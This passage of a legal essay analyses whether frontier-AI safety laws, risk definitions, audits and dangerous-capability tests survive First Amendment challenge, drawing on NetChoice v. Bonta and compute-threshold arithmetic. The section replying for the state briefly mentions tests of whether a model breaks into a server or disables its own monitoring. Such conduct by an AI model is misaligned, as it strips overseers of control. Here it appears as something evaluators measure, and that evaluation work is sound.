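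The weapons clause would probably survive in a law that uses it only to define what a developer must assess, at least against the objection that it regulates model speech. Its survival in a release ban is much less certain. The state's case would be strongest against a developer that refused to add an available filter, since the filter would block the dangerous answers and leave the rest of the model on the market. The case would be weakest if the state barred A outright while such a filter existed.

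### Why it is hard to strike down the whole definition

*Moody v. NetChoice* makes it risky to bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, against one of these definitions. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. Trade groups challenged both laws on their face, and the arguments were mainly about feeds such as Facebook's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't determined what else the laws covered, such as direct messages, or whether those applications were valid. In a facial challenge, a court must identify the law's full range of applications, decide which ones violate the First Amendment, and strike the law down only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the constitutional ones.

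As Barthold notes, this means that the Court's statements about platforms as editors weren't strictly necessary to the result, although a majority joined them.

If a developer asked a court to strike down the definition of catastrophic risk, the court would have to consider a model that explains how to culture a pathogen, one that operates the laboratory equipment, one that attacks a power grid unsupervised, and one that copies its own weights. It would also have to consider the legal consequences in each case, since the definition is used in requirements for risk summaries and incident reports and in a ban on false statements. The developer's free-speech objection might be right about the first model and still fail, because the definition has many legitimate applications to the others.

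The first version of New York's law would have had similar protection against a free-speech challenge. Most of the argument against its release ban is about models' answers about weapons, but the ban also covered models that commit crimes on their own.

A challenger would therefore do better to bring a narrower challenge. It could attack only the weapons clause as applied to text, or it could wait for an order against a particular model and bring an as-applied challenge, as Chiles did. A developer that waits has to risk a penalty or hold the model back in the meantime.

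*Moody* gives the duties to publish less protection from facial challenge. Two months after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a facial challenge in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where every covered company had the same duty. Every large frontier developer likewise must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk, including the weapons part, even if its model turns out to be as harmless as B. A challenger could concede that the definition has many valid uses and still attack that duty as a whole.

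## Duties to evaluate and audit models

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or require anyone to check the results. Other laws go further on testing or on checking the results. The free-speech problem is clearer in a duty to test than in a definition, because someone has to choose what to ask the model and decide which answers count as dangerous.

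### Four ways to use tests

| Design | Enacted example | Effect on Models A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe your own evaluations | SB 53 | The developer picks the tests, and its summaries for A and B differ |
| Carry out evaluations | EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer tests both models, and A needs more mitigation |
| Submit to an outside audit | Illinois SB 315 | The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, so both can pass |
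| Let test results decide coverage | One criterion in Annex XIII of the EU Act | General tests treat them alike, but a biology test separates them |

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework. This makes the duty to test binding, but the developer decides most of what the duty requires.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for example by getting around its refusals.

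### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the main way the law goes further than those of California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

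The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. (The official web page drops the superscript in 10^26 and prints "1026".) Only large frontier developers need an audit, so the requirement depends on compute and revenue rather than on what a model can say.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

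The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and recommend improvements where there were deviations. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website.

Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to test the model. An auditor could find that A's developer complied fully, because it tested A, found the dangerous ability, applied the safeguards in its framework and published an honest summary. But section 10 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer had claimed that A couldn't help with a biological weapon, the auditor might have to examine the test results, or ask for new ones, to judge whether the claim was false.

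The Illinois legislature seems to have been a little unsure how far its audit goes. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in section 15. But another section lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting.

A developer that objected to the audit on free-speech grounds would probably challenge the duty to publish the report, which would require it to post the auditor's criticism and recommendations on its own website even if it disagreed. The state could reply that the developer may post a rebuttal beside them, and that whether a company followed its own procedures is a fact about the company. The duty to publish the compliance finding looks easier to defend than the duty to publish the recommendations.

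### California's optional auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that prepare for audits without restoring the audit requirement that SB 53 lost.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, a way of designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in the state. Developers still have a reason to volunteer, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence if somebody later sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case.

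*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the California bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, so the claim is true only of the system of state-designated assessors.

AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A 2025 version analyzed by a California State Assembly committee defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires, and SB 53 does not require any audits.

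A developer has little to challenge when an audit is voluntary, because the state isn't compelling the developer to say or test anything. An auditor might object to the conditions for designation in a separate case.

### How evaluators find a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation in biology usually starts with specialists writing questions and an answer key. Evaluators then compare the model's score with human experts' scores. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions within their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

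A high score doesn't prove that the model would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask. Evaluators therefore also run uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

Anthropic described a trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The groups were small and the margins of error were wide. Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model under stricter safeguards.

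No law required that trial. If a state made it compulsory and required safeguards for any model with an uplift above 2, graders would read plans written with that model's help. The plans would score well if the model had told people useful things about biological weapons, so the numerical score would measure what the model communicates about a subject the state has named.

Models A and B would score about the same on a test of general reasoning, so the gap between their virology scores would come entirely from what they can tell someone.

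### What the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024

The precedent a challenger would want most is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act told online businesses to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment for each service that children were likely to use. The report had to address eight factors where they applied, including:

- whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content";
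- whether it could lead to harmful contacts, or let children witness harmful conduct;
- whether its algorithms or targeted advertising could harm children;
- whether it used design features to keep people online longer;
- whether, how and why it collected children's sensitive personal information.

The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate each risk before children got access. The attorney general could demand the reports, though they stayed confidential.

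In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith held for the panel that this duty probably violated the First Amendment on its face. California had described it as a way to manage data that affected speech only incidentally. Smith answered that a business can't estimate a child's chance of seeing harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. In the state's own example, which he used, a student researches eating disorders for school and then gets more material on the subject. To complete the report, the business would have to judge which of that material is bad for children.

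Smith also cited *Sorrell*'s sentence about creating and disseminating information to help explain why a forced report is speech, although Vermont had restricted information in that case and California was demanding it.

He applied strict scrutiny because, in his view, the reports compelled businesses to give opinions on controversial issues, and the duty to reduce the risks "deputizes" them as censors for the state. He refused to treat the reports as commercial speech because they weren't advertisements and went well beyond describing a product. He found that the law wasn't narrowly tailored, since California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children, or enforced existing criminal laws.

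Smith allowed the facial challenge because every covered business had to ask whether its service posed such a risk. Even a business whose service posed none would have to investigate before it could say so. A compulsory biology test would put B's developer in the same position.

### Assessments that don't turn on content

The opinion is less hostile to risk assessments in general than challengers may suggest. When a group supporting California warned that the ruling would endanger similar reports under the state's consumer privacy law, Smith called the concern misguided. The privacy rules he compared required large data businesses to disclose figures he considered purely factual, such as how many customers had asked them to delete information.

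He added that requiring businesses to measure certain risks of their services and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem", but this requirement did because the risk was that children would see disfavored speech. In a footnote, he left open whether California could require a report limited to addictive design features or the collection of sensitive data.

Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, nonetheless expected the decision to help invalidate risk-assessment duties in privacy and AI laws (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, 2024). The privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief on California's side, describes the flaw more narrowly in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), as a duty to evaluate whether data practices steer children toward harmful content. EPIC's description is closer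 to the opinion, but even under that reading a court might strike down a compulsory biology test for models, since it would also measure what a person could learn from a service.

A state could still distinguish the case, because California's blocked law made businesses decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" content, which might include news about a school shooting or advice on grief. The definition of catastrophic risk includes casualty and damage figures, which leave a developer much less to decide. The duty to mitigate comes closest to the blocked law. A state that copied Article 55 would face that problem, because it would be ordering a company to find dangerous answers and then do something about them.

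### The second appeal

The case went back to the trial court, which blocked the whole act again. California appealed, and the same three judges ruled on March 12, 2026. The assessment duty wasn't part of this appeal and remained blocked (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Ninth Circuit).

The panel rejected the facial challenge to the act's coverage definition but did not go as far as California had asked. The state had argued that the definition regulates nothing and only identifies who must follow the other provisions. But the judges wrote in a footnote that an objection to what covered businesses must do belongs in a challenge to those duties. This supports treating coverage triggers and duty triggers separately.

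The judges also kept several restrictions on the use of children's data blocked, along with a ban on manipulative design, because the wording was too vague. A practice "materially detrimental" to a child might be one that causes sexual exploitation, lost sleep or hurt feelings. A rule requiring "adequate" biology tests, with no protocol or passing score, might also be too vague.

The ruling took effect on April 3, and many other parts of the act came into force, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the case went back to the trial court again. The Ninth Circuit has upheld two preliminary injunctions in part, but there is no final judgment on the act.

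### Four replies from the state

**Governments already require product tests.** Drug companies run clinical trials, carmakers must meet crash standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency can order chemical companies to test their products. Courts don't treat those duties as censorship. The comparison works well for a test of whether A or B damages a computer network, but less well for biology questions, because a crash test measures what a car does to a body and the questions measure what a reader could learn. The biology questions are closer to a law that made publishers test how much each chemistry textbook helps a reader make poison. Under that law, A's developer would be like the publisher of an advanced textbook, and B's would be like a cookbook publisher who still has to rule out poison recipes.

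**Measuring is conduct.** A law could require developers to run a test and keep the results, but not to publish or explain them. That would avoid much of the *NetChoice* problem, since a score against a fixed answer key isn't an opinion about what is harmful. Models A and B would take the same test, and neither score would limit what the model may output. This argument is much weaker once a score has consequences. If 45 correct answers out of 50 meant that the developer had to retrain A, while B could be sold unchanged, the state would be burdening A because of the information it can provide.

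Smith argued that sending the report only to an agency would not avoid the First Amendment altogether. He cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately disclose their major donors to the state. Confidentiality would keep the details of A's abilities from terrorists, but A's developer would still have to give the state its judgment, and B's developer would still have to investigate. Smith accepted that secrecy might reduce the burden, but noted that a secret report does little to inform the public.

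**Some tests score what a model does.** Evaluators can put a model in an isolated network and check whether it breaks into a server, or give it a task and check whether it disables its own monitoring. A and B differ only in biology, so they would get the same results on these tests. In *NetChoice* the court left room for assessments of design features, and testing what a system does by itself is even further from assessing what a child reads on a web page. This is the state's best reply, but it can't justify the biology questions. To rely on it, a state would have to put its cyberattack and biology tests in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

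### What compute thresholds miss

If tests are so exposed to challenge, a legislature might prefer to rely on compute alone. The difficulty is that compute thresholds lose accuracy as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, then *t* months after A's training a developer could match A with:

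compute needed ≈ 3×10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

The result drops below 10^26 after about 13 months and reaches C's 8×10^24 after about three and a half years. Both estimates are rough. The study's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the drop below 10^26 could take 8 to 22 months.

DeepSeek-V3, an efficient Chinese model released in December 2024, performed comparably to the leading closed models of the time, according to its developer. It uses 37 billion parameters to process each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3×10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Its successors could be dangerous even if DeepSeek-V3 was not.

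*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), however, found that most of the measured gain came from improvements that help large training runs far more than small ones, and concluded that small models have improved much more slowly than the earlier estimate implied. If this is right, models like C will be rarer than the formula suggests. Leading developers also keep using more compute, so a threshold of 10^26 may still catch the newest models while missing older abilities in models trained with less compute.

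A legislature could lower the threshold to 5×10^24, which would cover model C along with many harmless models, or it could add a capability test. Either the state would run the test, as the EU's AI Office can, or developers not otherwise covered by the law would have to test their models to find out whether it applies to them. Requiring developers to run the test would put the speech burden on more companies, including small ones.

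A broad test of reasoning and coding would cover C, but also a cheap version of B, which is harmless. A virology test would cover C and exclude the cheap version of B, but it would be more exposed to constitutional challenge than the broad test.

A law might cover any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or passes a virology test. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling, a facial challenge to that definition would be difficult, because the law would cover models A and B without anyone reading their answers. Model C's developer could still bring an as-applied challenge, because only the virology test would cover C. If efficient models became common, more of the law's coverage would depend on that test, which would make the facial challenge easier to win.
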